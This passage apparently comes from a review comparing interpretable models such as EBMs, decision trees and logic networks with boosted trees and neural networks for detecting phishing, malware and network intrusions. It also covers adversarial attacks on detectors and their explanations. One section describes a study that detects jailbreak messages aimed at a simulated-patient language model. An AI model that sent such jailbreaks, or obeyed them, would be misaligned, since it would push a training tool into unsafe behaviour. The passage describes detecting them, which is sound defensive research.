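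Elo ratings, like ranks, do not show the size of the losses. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. In classification it is 22% for the tuned EBM, 19% for tuned LightGBM and 4% for LimiX-2. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, which counts as an error of 0.100, then at these averages the best model would have an AUC of about 0.922 and LightGBM about 0.903. Boosted trees therefore have a consistent but small advantage over the EBM, and the best foundation models have a larger one.

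The tuned EBM's gap to the best model has widened quickly. Its improvability across all 51 datasets was 14.4% in *TabArena* in 2025 and 20.6% in October 2026. LightGBM's rose from 8.3% to 17.1% over the same period, so the EBM's gap widened mainly because better foundation models arrived.

These results may overstate how well foundation models would do in security work. The TabArena leaderboard covers small and medium datasets in which training and test examples come from the same distribution, but attacks change over time. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include tests on later data and on groups absent from training. Based on its Elo ratings for classification, Kumo-Tabular would beat tuned CatBoost about 80% of the time, compared with 95% on TabArena. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the shift over time may not be the cause.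 None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is an EBM.

### The cost of leaving out pair terms

An EBM without pair terms is easier to read, but on some tasks it loses nearly all its predictive power. In one of Krishnamoorthy's synthetic datasets, the label depends on three products of two features, and no feature is informative by itself, so an EBM without pair terms would have had no signal to fit. An EBM with five pair terms reached an AUC of 0.969, slightly above LightGBM's 0.960.

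Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, tested EBMs on 55 regression datasets. They left out pair terms to save computing time, which they acknowledge may understate what EBMs can do. Among eight models that run without a graphics processor, the EBM had a mean rank of 4.24, against 3.47 for XGBoost and 4.40 for a random forest. The differences between these three were not statistically significant.

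The EBM does less well when judged by the size of its errors. Gerber and Lloyd report *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, adjusted for the number of features. On 13 datasets from engineering and simulation, the EBM's average *R*² was 0.796, compared with 0.875 for XGBoost. Even a single decision tree averaged 0.820, although its mean rank on these datasets was worse than the EBM's. The EBM must have lost heavily to the tree on a few datasets while beating it narrowly on many others. In the other three groups of datasets, the EBM's average was only 0.023 to 0.026 below XGBoost's.

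One likely reason is that physical quantities often multiply. An object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and adding a curve for mass to a curve for speed cannot reproduce that. Multiplication is less of a problem for a classifier that works in log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds a term to the log-odds. This may also partly explain why EBMs do relatively better in classification on TabArena.

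A disagreement between two other studies also suggests that pair terms help. Kraus and colleagues found that their method, a neural network with a separate curve for each feature, could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often did better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study setting the number of pair terms to zero.

### What one- and two-feature terms cannot learn

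An additive model cannot represent some patterns even with every possible pair term. Suppose A, B and C are independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all inputs. An input is malicious if it has exactly one of them or all three, and benign otherwise.

| A | B | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | benign | malicious |
| no | yes | malicious | benign |
| yes | no | malicious | benign |
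| yes | yes | benign | malicious |

Every row contains one malicious and one benign case, so knowing A and B without C doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of any other pair and of each feature alone.

An additive model must fail here because its scores for the four malicious cases have the same total as its scores for the four benign ones, whatever numbers the model contains. Each cell of the pair table for A and B applies to exactly one malicious case and one benign case, so it adds the same amount to both totals. The same is true of the other two pair tables. Each single-feature value applies to two malicious and two benign cases, and the constant applies to four of each. Because the totals are equal, no threshold can have all the malicious cases above it and all the benign ones below. The best fit by the usual training loss is a score of 0 for every input, which is a probability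 of 0.5.

A decision tree that tests A, then B, then C classifies every case correctly, and boosted ensembles often use trees at least that deep. But this tree is hard to find, because training usually chooses one test at a time by how much it reduces the error, and here the first test doesn't reduce it at all. Krishnamoorthy's panel includes a dataset of this type, in which the label depends on two groups of three features. All six models, including LightGBM and XGBoost, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52.

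An additive model can handle some patterns that depend on three features together. If an input is malicious only when A, B and C are all present, the model can give each feature one point and set the threshold at 2.5. It has more difficulty when a third feature changes how two others combine. In real data, the features in such a combination usually have some effect of their own. Boosted trees can use that effect to choose a first split and then find the rest of the pattern, while an EBM can learn only the part that fits into single-feature curves and pair tables.

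Some neural networks avoid the limit by adding an unrestricted term. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) propose one, *NAMformer*, in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*. It adds one curve per feature to the output of a neural network that takes all the features as input together. It ranked ahead of the EBM with pair terms among the models they count as interpretable. A person can read its curves, but the extra term can change the score for reasons the curves do not show, so NAMformer is only partly a glass box by the definition used here for detectors.

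### Using a foundation model to choose the interactions

A foundation model can also improve an EBM without replacing it. *TabDistill*, the method in Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, works in four steps:

1. Give the labelled data to a foundation model.
2. For each example, hide different sets of features and record how the prediction changes.
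3. Use these changes to identify the groups of two or three features that interact most strongly for that example.
4. Count how often each group appears across the examples, and give the most frequent ones to an EBM as terms.

The final detector would be an ordinary EBM with some three-feature terms, so its explanations would remain faithful. The black box would affect only which terms the EBM has. A three-feature term could solve the example with A, B and C, because a table of eight cells can hold the right answer for each combination of values. When the features are numeric, a three-feature term is harder to display than a two-feature term because it needs a series of heat maps instead of one.

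Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing one to eight interactions for an EBM on 79 small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 examples and 10 features. *TabDistill* had an average rank of 3.05 in classification and 3.52 in regression, compared with 3.81 and 4.64 for FAST. The choice of method mattered most when the EBM could have only a few interactions, which is also when it is easiest to read.

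In a separate comparison on regression datasets, an EBM with four interactions chosen this way had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, compared with 3.30 for XGBoost and 1.63 for the foundation model TabPFN. The result is encouraging for small datasets, but ranks do not measure how much of the accuracy gap the EBM closed.

### The cost of a smaller model

An EBM is readable because of how it organises its numbers, and it can still have thousands of them. On Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, the average EBM used 2,278 table cells, while the average LightGBM model had 3,051 leaves. An organisation that wants someone to check every part of a detector may need a much smaller model.

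In these tests, using a very small model reduced accuracy more than choosing an EBM over boosted trees did. On the real datasets, RuleFit, which builds a short list of rules from a tree ensemble, averaged 133 rules and other terms and had a mean AUC of 0.9003, which is 0.008 below the EBM. The EBM was only 0.001 below LightGBM. Across all 40 datasets, the difference between RuleFit and the EBM was statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a single RuleFit rule can combine several features.

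Smaller models can also take longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary decision trees with a method that searches for the best small tree. The search took about a hundred times as long and produced much smaller trees that were only slightly less accurate.

### Training and prediction time

EBMs are slower to train than most boosted trees because they take many tiny steps and repeat the whole procedure on different portions of the data. Krishnamoorthy's EBMs took an average of 2.3 seconds to fit, compared with 0.4 seconds for LightGBM. Choosing the settings took 21 seconds for the EBMs and 8 seconds for LightGBM.

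A thorough search makes the difference more noticeable. *TabArena* reports these times in seconds per 1,000 rows, with predictions from the best single version of each model:

| Model | Training and tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,332 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM | 417 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 693 | not listed |
| CatBoost | 1,658 | 0.08 |

Training an EBM with default settings took 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows. The full search over settings raised the Elo rating of the best single version only from 1,202 to 1,236, so an engineer who retrains a detector every day might reasonably search less often. Combining several versions from the search raised the rating to 1,292 but made prediction about ten times slower.

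The EBM's simplicity saves time during prediction. At the listed speed, an EBM could score a million emails in about 20 seconds. A tuned ensemble of TabPFN v2, a foundation model that was current when *TabArena* appeared, took 21 seconds per 1,000 rows, so it would take about six hours to score the same emails.

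## How accurate are glass-box detectors of phishing, malware and intrusions?

On phishing data, EBMs tend to be slightly less accurate than boosted trees. In the broadest comparison, which used 12 datasets, the average gap was about one percentage point. There is less evidence on malware and network intrusion, and most of it comes from other readable models, such as decision trees and logical rules. In nearly all these tests, between a tenth and a half of the inputs were malicious, so the scores don't reliably indicate how many false alarms the detectors would raise in an ordinary inbox or network, where malicious inputs are much rarer.

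### A detector for email warnings

In *Explaining Phishing Attacks*, Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023) wanted a detector whose decisions could be explained in a warning to ordinary email users. They collected more than 140 features from earlier research and dropped those that took too long to compute or that they could not explain briefly to a layperson. They reduced the remaining 66 to 18 by grouping similar ones. The final features include the number of links, the age of the linked domain, and whether a link leads somewhere other than the address it displays. They wrote two warning messages for each feature. When the detector flags an email, the software picks one of the three most influential features at random and shows one of its two messages, because people stop noticing a warning that always looks the same.

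The researchers tested seven models on 2,962 legitimate emails and 1,452 phishing emails. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part on a model trained on the other four. Five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 98.3% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 0.996 |
| Random forest | 98.9% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.999 |
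| Decision tree | 96.0% | 95.9% | 2.0% | 0.988 |
| Logistic regression | 96.4% | 90.4% | 1.7% | 0.981 |
| Deep neural network | 85.7% | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.971 |

They favoured the EBM because it had the highest recall and needed no separate explanation method. In a real inbox, the random forest might be the better choice. If 200 in every million emails are phishing, the EBM would catch about two more of them than the random forest, but it would raise about 8,000 false alarms, compared with the random forest's 5,000. Raising the EBM's threshold could reduce its false alarms, but the random forest might still perform better, given its higher AUC.

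The comparison includes no boosted trees, and its neural networks look badly trained. The deep network had a lower AUC than logistic regression, even though a neural network can represent any logistic regression model.

The data also date back to 2008, and 2,319 of the legitimate emails came from a collection that supplied no phishing emails. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising that collection's style. Features such as domain age are also risky, because a lookup made years after an email arrived would find most phishing sites gone.

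### Phishing websites

*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box and White-Box Machine Learning Model in Phishing Detection* (Fajar, Yazid and Budi, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It compares an EBM and XGBoost trained on 12 public datasets, mostly of web addresses and pages. XGBoost was more accurate on eight, the EBM on two, and they tied on two. The table gives five of the results, with XGBoost's figure first in each pair.

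| Examples | Accuracy | False positive rate | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,055 | 97.4% / 94.8% | 2.9% / 6.2% | 2 / 12 |
| 88,647 | 97.6% / 97.2% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 4 / 454 |
| 129,698 | 97.5% / 97.7% | 2.8% / 2.3% | 22 / 3,582 |
| 247,950 | 91.0% / 89.2% | 6.4% / 8.2% | 23 / 2,343 |
| 662,591 | 82.6% / 79.7% | 20.7% / 24.5% | 9 / 10,804 |

On the smallest dataset, the EBM was less than three points behind in accuracy but had more than twice the false positive rate. Running time was a bigger problem on large datasets, where the EBM took up to three hours and XGBoost took seconds.

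The paper's precision and false positive rate for the EBM can't both be right. It reports a precision of 99.99% and a false positive rate of 7.40% on a dataset of 235,795 web addresses. About 43% of those addresses are phishing, so with that false positive rate, precision could be at most about 91%.

That dataset is also so easy that accuracy on it doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. *Enhancing Phishing Detection through Feature Importance Analysis and Explainable AI* (Fajar, Yazid and Budi, 2024) found that XGBoost was 99.6% accurate on it with a single feature, a similarity index for the address. An XGBoost model with one feature is itself a glass-box model, because a single curve shows how its output depends on that feature.

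This second study compared the EBM with XGBoost, CatBoost and a random forest on nine datasets, most of them the same as before. The EBM was more accurate than XGBoost on eight of the nine. This reversal is probably due to the number of features each model used, which differed because the researchers repeatedly dropped the least useful features for each model. The EBM had more features than XGBoost on all eight datasets where it was more accurate (39 against 9 on one of them) and fewer on the one where it was less accurate.

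The results for CatBoost are more convincing. It beat the EBM on seven datasets, each time with no more features than the EBM had.

The researchers also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. Using SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because some test examples will be blends of training examples.

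### An EBM for Windows malware

A 2023 poster by de Mello, Lemos and Simoni, *Explainable Boosting Classifier for malware detection and local explanation*, describes an EBM trained on Windows program files. The team collected 14,000 malicious and 14,000 benign files between January and March 2022, trained on the oldest 10,000 of each and kept the newest for testing. This is more realistic than a random split because a deployed detector has to classify files newer than its training data. But the poster gives no results for any other model, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model.

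The EBM had an accuracy of 0.97, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.80 for malware. It wrongly flagged 3% of benign files. Together, these scores imply that only about 11% of the test files were malware. If half had been malware, the precision would have been 0.97.

Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, and so handles 48 in an eight-hour day. Her day depends heavily on how common malware is:

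| | 11% of files are malware | 0.1% of files are malware |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Real malware among her 48 alarms | 38 | 1 or 2 |
| Time spent on false alarms | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 45 min |

In the first column, four out of five alarms are real. In the second, the detector has the same recall and false positive rate, but the analyst spends nearly all her time on false alarms. If the organisation sees 10,000 new files a day, it gets about 310 alarms, of which ten are real. Checking them all would occupy six or seven analysts. To reach a precision of 0.80 in the second column, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.025%.

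Explanations might not speed this up. De Mello and colleagues found that understanding the EBM's explanations took a long time and required a security specialist. An alarm on a benign file could also have several causes. For example, a legitimate encryption program behaves much like some malware.

### Rules and logic on the EMBER dataset

Much research on malware detection uses EMBER, a public dataset released in 2018 that describes 1.1 million Windows program files. Of these, 400,000 are labelled malicious, 400,000 are labelled benign, and the rest are unlabelled. EMBER records properties of each file that can be measured without running it, including its size, whether it has a digital signature, which system functions it imports, and how often each byte value occurs.

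*A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis* (Homola, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) leaves out byte counts because they mean little to an analyst, even though they can help a classifier. It turns the other measurements into yes-or-no features, such as whether the file is signed or can write to other files. It summarises results for several kinds of explainable detector but is not intended as a rigorous comparison.

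| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with post-hoc explanation | 91.3% | 7% |
| Decision tree with 200 features | 91.6% | 9.1% |
| Logic explained network | 92.3% | 6.5% |

With readable features, the decision tree was about as accurate as the ordinary neural network, although it raised more false alarms. Black boxes that also use the unreadable features may do better, but it isn't clear by how much. Homola and colleagues give the best accuracy as about 92%, while *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) lists 93.6% for LightGBM and 95% for a neural network. If the higher figures are right, giving up unreadable features may reduce accuracy more than choosing a readable model does.

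Homola and colleagues also tried to replace the neural network with rules. They extended Anchor, a post-hoc method that finds a few conditions that are enough to determine the network's output for one file, to produce rules for the whole dataset. Using the rules instead of the network lowered the F1 score, an average of precision and recall weighted towards the lower of the two, from 91% to 80%, and raised the false positive rate from 7% to 12%. An analyst reading the rules would get a noticeably inaccurate picture of the detector.

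Concept learning builds rules directly from the data by searching for a logical description that fits the malware but not the benign files. One description covers files with at least three writable sections that have non-standard names. The search is so slow that the main experiments used only 1,000 files, and the best F1 score was 77%. Learning separate descriptions for five malware families and flagging any file that matched one of them raised the score to 91%, with a false positive rate of 0.24%, but recognising five known families is easier than detecting malware in general.

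Logic explained networks are designed to combine the accuracy of a neural network with readable rules. The inputs are yes-or-no features, and training pushes the network to use few of them. Software then extracts a short rule for each file, such as "has a high-entropy section, is not a library, and has no debugging information". High entropy means the bytes look random, often because someone has compressed or encrypted the code to hide it. A security expert who reviewed several of these rules found them all plausible. The software joins the most useful rules with "or" to describe the whole detector.

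Anthony and colleagues got their best accuracy, 92.3%, with 1,000 features. With only ten features, accuracy fell to 80.1% and the false positive rate rose to 24.5%. They copied the black-box scores from other papers instead of running those models, so small differences mean little. For instance, LightGBM's listed accuracy and recall imply a false positive rate of 7.8% on a balanced test set, but the listed rate is about 6%.

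The 92.3% is also the accuracy of the network, not of the rules that people read. The most accurate rule sets were too long to understand, and the shorter ones were less accurate. An organisation can deploy a short rule set as a true glass-box detector and accept lower accuracy, or deploy the network and treat the rules as an approximate explanation.

None of these EMBER experiments included an EBM, whose curves would have had no advantage over logistic regression on yes-or-no features.

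### Network intrusions

*GlassBoost* (2025) describes a very small intrusion detector, a single shallow decision tree. The method trains XGBoost, ranks the features by how much they reduce its error, and then trains the tree on the top few. The tree learns from the true labels, not from XGBoost's outputs, so it is a standalone detector.

The data are one Wednesday's traffic from CICIDS2017, a popular benchmark with known errors. That day's traffic contains 692,703 records of network connections, about 36% of them malicious.

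| | XGBoost | Tree, depth 4 | Tree, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 62 | 8 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 99.60% | 98.68% | 96.70% |
| Precision | 99.21% | 98.43% | 93.20% |
| Recall | 99.70% | 97.92% | 98.03% |

The depth-4 tree has ten leaves, so ten if-then rules describe it completely. Its accuracy is less than one point below XGBoost's, but it makes more than three times as many errors. It misses about 2.1% of attacks, compared with 0.3% for XGBoost, and its false positive rate is roughly 0.9%, compared with 0.45%. The two models had different test sets, so these ratios are approximate.

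The paper also reports that *GlassBoost* outperforms SHAP, meaning only that trees performed better when trained on features chosen by XGBoost's own ranking than on features chosen by SHAP.

The rules are readable enough to reveal a likely flaw. One rule flags traffic based on how much the sizes of returning packets vary and whether the destination port is above or below 261.5. A port number identifies a service, such as a web server, so whether it is high or low has no meaning. The tree may have learned which services the attackers targeted that Wednesday, and it could fail if they targeted others. XGBoost also ranked destination port highly, but a ranking would not have shown the threshold.

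The main test of EBMs on intrusion data also attacked them, so its clean scores are best read beside the results of those attacks.

### Turning text into readable features

Some features that software extracts from a text, such as the number of links, are easy to check. Judging whether a message sounds professional is harder, and engineers increasingly use language models for such judgments.

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) took this approach on a platform where medical students practise by questioning simulated patients. A jailbreak here is a message that tries to push the patient into unsafe or off-task behaviour. Six people rated 2,302 messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction. The researchers trained a neural language model to predict each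 rating from the text, then gave the four predicted ratings to simple classifiers.

They did not test an EBM, but two of their classifiers, logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, are additive. Naive Bayes treats the ratings as independent within each class, so its log-odds score is a constant plus one curve per rating, which makes it a GAM. The test set had 281 messages from conversations not used in training and, judging by the scores, 61 were jailbreaks.

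| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught, of 61 | False alarms, of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes | 51 | 19 |
| Random forest | 50 | 17 |
| XGBoost | 51 | 22 |

The differences are only a few messages, so additivity seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. Extracting the features automatically reduced it more. When logistic regression used the human ratings instead, it caught 53 jailbreaks with 10 false alarms, and its precision rose from 0.70 to 0.84.

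The extraction step also limits what a person can learn from an explanation. The detector wrongly flagged the unfinished message "Jimmy you have any kind" because the language model that extracts the features gave it low ratings. Logistic regression shows exactly how much each rating added to the score, but not why the ratings were so low. The design still has an advantage over a single black box, because a reviewer can compare each rating with her own reading of the message and see which one is wrong.

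*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a neural network with the opaque step inside the detector. Like the image networks that Rudin suggests, XSEC uses prototypes. It learns small groups of features and a prototype for each group, and an input's similarity to the prototypes determines the output. Its accuracy averaged 97.33% across five tasks, which included detecting phishing websites, malware and network intrusions.

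XSEC's explanation lists the features in the groups that best matched the predicted class. Unlike methods that rely on random sampling, XSEC always gives the same explanation for the same input. But its similarity measure is as hard to interpret as it is in the image networks, so an analyst can see that the number of links and images mattered together, but not how. The explanation also leaves out matches with other classes, even though those matches can affect the output. XSEC is therefore more transparent than an ordinary neural network but less transparent than an EBM.

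### How the tests affect the scores

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, logistic regression had a precision of 0.92 in cross-validation on the training conversations but only 0.70 on the held-out conversations. Most of this drop came from the change in the mix of classes rather than from worse detection. Judging from the cross-validation scores, about half of the messages in cross-validation were jailbreaks, compared with 22% in the held-out test. With recall and false positive rate unchanged, that difference alone would lower precision to about 0.77.

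One phishing campaign can send thousands of similar emails, and one network attack can produce thousands of similar records. A random split can put some of these in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can score well by memorising the campaign or attack. Splitting by date, as de Mello and colleagues did, makes this less likely. It might also change the models' ranking, because a flexible black box may be better at memorising than an EBM, but none of these comparisons tested that.

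The choice of settings can favour either the glass-box model or the models it is compared with. Greco and colleagues tuned the other models but listed the EBM as having no settings to configure, although an engineer can change its learning rate, its number of pair terms and many other settings. Their EBM might have improved with tuning. *GlassBoost* limited XGBoost to 50 trees because it used XGBoost to rank features, so the loss of accuracy from using one small tree could be larger than it appears.

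According to *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sommer and Paxson observed in 2010 that even high-performing intrusion detectors raised too many false alarms in production, and that opaque models were a major reason laboratory results did not carry over to real use. Opacity cannot be the only reason, since results from a readable model tested on an unrealistic mix of inputs will not carry over either.

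It would be more useful to set every model's threshold to give the same acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and then compare recall. This requires many benign samples. In the Bari study, 0.1% of the legitimate emails is about three messages, so a single unusual email could change the result. Anthony and colleagues used 200,000 EMBER files for testing. If half were benign, 0.1% would be 100 files, enough to measure the difference between an EBM and a boosted ensemble with reasonable confidence.

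## Can attackers exploit or distort the explanations?

An explanation can misrepresent the model, change when someone slightly alters the input, or reveal to an attacker what the detector relies on. A glass-box model largely prevents misrepresentation, but the other two risks still apply.

| Risk | Post-hoc explanation | An EBM's own terms |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports the model | Yes, by accident or by design | No, if the reader has the real, centred tables |
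| Changes after a slight change to the input | Yes, even for features that stayed the same | Yes, but only in terms that include an altered feature |
| Informs an attacker | Yes | Yes, and more exactly |

### Explanations that misreport the model

LIME and SHAP explain a model partly from its scores on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any it will meet in use. The model's builder can therefore distort the explanation by changing those scores, without changing real decisions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that based their decisions about real people on race or gender alone, yet both methods produced explanations that looked harmless. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the test in ten experiments. In nine, LIME and SHAP gave the top rank to the feature the model really used in at most 5% of cases. In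 the other, they still gave it to a decoy more often than to the real feature.

These experiments were about discrimination, but a company that sells detectors could have a similar motive. Suppose its email filter flags messages mainly because of the sender's country. A buyer who checks the filter with SHAP might see only reasons about wording and links.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from those in which the provider and the reader of an explanation have opposing interests. An engineer and an analyst on the same security team both want accurate explanations, so deliberate misreporting is mainly a concern with detectors from outside the team. Even when a model is built honestly, the provider can influence its explanations by choosing the explanation method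 and its settings. In the earlier example, changing the background data lowered one SHAP value from 2.03 to 0.23, and both numbers were correct. The paper argues that an outside examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and usually learns more by testing the decisions directly.

*Rule of Thumb* proposes a method that needs no artificial inputs. It fits an additive model to the black box's existing outputs on real data, and hides random sets of features during the fitting. It ranked the true feature first in more than 89% of cases in each of the ten experiments. However, it measures how well a feature predicts the output, so like conditional SHAP it can credit a feature that the detector never uses.

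*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys other defences. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on these defences. For any explanation method that meets certain natural conditions, there are datasets and models on which it cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Audits based on explanations can still reveal problems, but they cannot guarantee that none exist.

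An EBM's terms always match its score, because the software calculates the score by adding them up. The example email scored 1.7, including 0.9 for the brand name. If the builder set the brand name's table entry to zero to hide its contribution, the email would score 0.8.

Even with this guarantee, an explanation can be presented misleadingly. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that adding a constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. A dishonest supplier could lower every value in the brand-name table by 0.9 and raise every value in the domain-age table by 0.9. The email would still score 1.7, but its explanation would show 0 for the brand name and 3.1 for domain age. Centring the tables rules this out. A buyer with the tables could also detect the change, because an address with a brand name would still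 score 1.0 more than one without.

The terms also explain only the step from features to score. If one feature is a reputation rating from another company's black box, the EBM shows how much the rating contributed to the score but not how the rating was produced.

### Explanations that change with the input

An attacker who cannot modify the model can still alter its input. According to Nadeem and colleagues, small changes to the input can alter either the explanation or the prediction without altering the other. They warn that malware authors could evade a detector and hide the features they used to do it. Interpretable models are also sensitive to small changes.

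Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how such changes affect both the predictions and the SHAP values of random forests and XGBoost. They used four security datasets and let the attacks change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their two indices are

robustness = (1/ε_max) ∫ *A*(ε) dε

stability = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ [*D*(ε)/*D*(ε_max)] dε,

where both integrals run from 0 to ε_max. Here ε is the largest change allowed to any feature, ε_max is 0.3, *A*(ε) is the accuracy under attack, and *D*(ε) is the average absolute change in the SHAP values. The robustness index is therefore the average accuracy over all sizes of change. The stability index is 0.5 if the SHAP values drift in proportion to the size of the change, and close to 0 if nearly all the drift happens at the smallest changes.

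The table compares two query-only attacks, one that estimates the slope of the score and one that searches at random. The stability figures come from the slope-based attack.

| Dataset | Model | Robustness, slope-based attack | Robustness, random search | Explanation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.111 |
| | Random forest | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.068 |
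| | Random forest | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.159 |
| | Random forest | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.056 |
| | Random forest | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.140 |

XGBoost's explanations score only about 0.06 to 0.16 on the stability index. The researchers tested ten evenly spaced sizes of change, starting at zero. If drift reached its maximum at the smallest non-zero size and stayed there, the index would be 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost got this score on the encrypted traffic.

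A small drift can give as low an index as a large one. If every SHAP value moved by 0.001 at the smallest change and then stayed there, the index would still be low. In the random-search attack on the encrypted traffic, XGBoost had the better index, 0.176 against 0.093, although its SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the random forest's. The comparison of distances is itself uncertain, because XGBoost's values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds is at most 0.025 in probability, and much less when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1.

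The random seed can also change which of the two models is more stable. Over five repetitions with the slope-based attack, the random forest was more stable every time on UNSW-NB15 but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) reports more reassuring results for XGBoost. Tolay made much smaller changes to 100 network traffic records and kept only changes that left the predicted class the same and moved the model's confidence by no more than 0.05. The table shows the average agreement between the explanations before and after the change, where 1 is perfect agreement.

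| Model | Agreement in feature ranking | Overlap of the top five features |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.885 |
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 0.866 |

For XGBoost, a typical change replaced one of the top five features but barely changed the overall ranking. An analyst who sees only the top few features would therefore notice more instability than one who sees the full ranking. For all three models, the sizes of the SHAP values also drifted more for attacks than for benign traffic, which matters because analysts mostly read explanations of suspected attacks. The random forest's explanations were more stable, but computing them for 5,000 records took 701 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for XGBoost.

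Neither study tested an EBM. An EBM's contributions can also jump when a small change moves a value into the next bin. But changing one feature can affect only that feature's contribution and those of any pair terms that include it. An analyst comparing two versions of a phishing email could therefore trace every difference between their EBM explanations to something the attacker changed. If a model has interactions, changing one feature can also change another feature's SHAP value. In model A from the earlier example, removing the brand name lowers the SHAP value of the recent domain, although the domain is the same.

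An explanation should change when the basis for the model's prediction changes, so drift is not necessarily an error. Exact SHAP values can drift a great deal and still be correct at every point.

### Why an unsuitable attack makes a detector look robust

On the phishing data, the slope-based attack left XGBoost with an average accuracy of 0.98, almost the same as on unaltered inputs. Random search reduced the average to 0.36, which is worse than guessing on a dataset that is half phishing. Testing with only the slope-based attack would have made XGBoost look highly robust.

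The slope-based attack fails because XGBoost's score is piecewise constant. Each tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so a tiny change to a feature usually leaves the score unchanged, and the estimated slope is zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and its changes are little better than random noise. More queries did not help on the phishing data. The same attack was more effective against the random forest, whose score is smoother because it averages many trees.

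Even these ineffective changes disturbed XGBoost's SHAP values. An attack can therefore fail to stop an alarm but still change the reasons the analyst sees. Rajhans and Khawarey checked whether the failed attack had caused the low stability. Under random search on the phishing data, XGBoost's stability was still only 0.117, compared with 0.230 for the random forest.

EBMs have piecewise-constant scores too, because binning and small trees make both the curves and the pair terms step functions (*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, 2025). Suppose the address-length table adds 0.7 to the score for addresses of 90 to 99 characters and 0.2 for those of 80 to 89. Shortening a 96-character address by one character has no effect, so the estimated slope is zero, but shortening it to 89 characters lowers the score by 0.5.

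A slope-based test could therefore make an EBM look much more robust than it is. The size of the error would depend on bin width. A tester who has the tables doesn't need slopes, because she can calculate from the table entries how far the score can fall.

The random-search attacks changed each feature independently, which can produce impossible records, such as a connection whose byte count doesn't fit its packet count. Real attackers have less freedom, so a robustness index of 0.36 may exaggerate how easily they could evade the detector.

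### Does a readable model help attackers?

*Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (2025), a review of 135 studies, describes explainability as a risk as well as a benefit because attackers can use explanations to find a detector's weaknesses. Nadeem and colleagues cite an attack on the training of malware detectors that was up to three times as successful when the attackers used SHAP.

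Explanations can also make a model easier to copy, which gives an attacker a private version to practise on. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, 10 queries that returned explanations were as useful for copying an image classifier as 1,000 that returned only labels. The advantage is often smaller. In another study, explanations raised the accuracy of the copies by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points on four image datasets.

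The standard argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where engineers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key. If a detector is safe only while nobody understands it, a single leak can defeat it. Secrecy is also weak protection because attackers can probe a black box and study its outputs. Oksuz and colleagues found that attackers can derive their own explanations from a model that releases none, and so keep part of the advantage that released explanations would give them.

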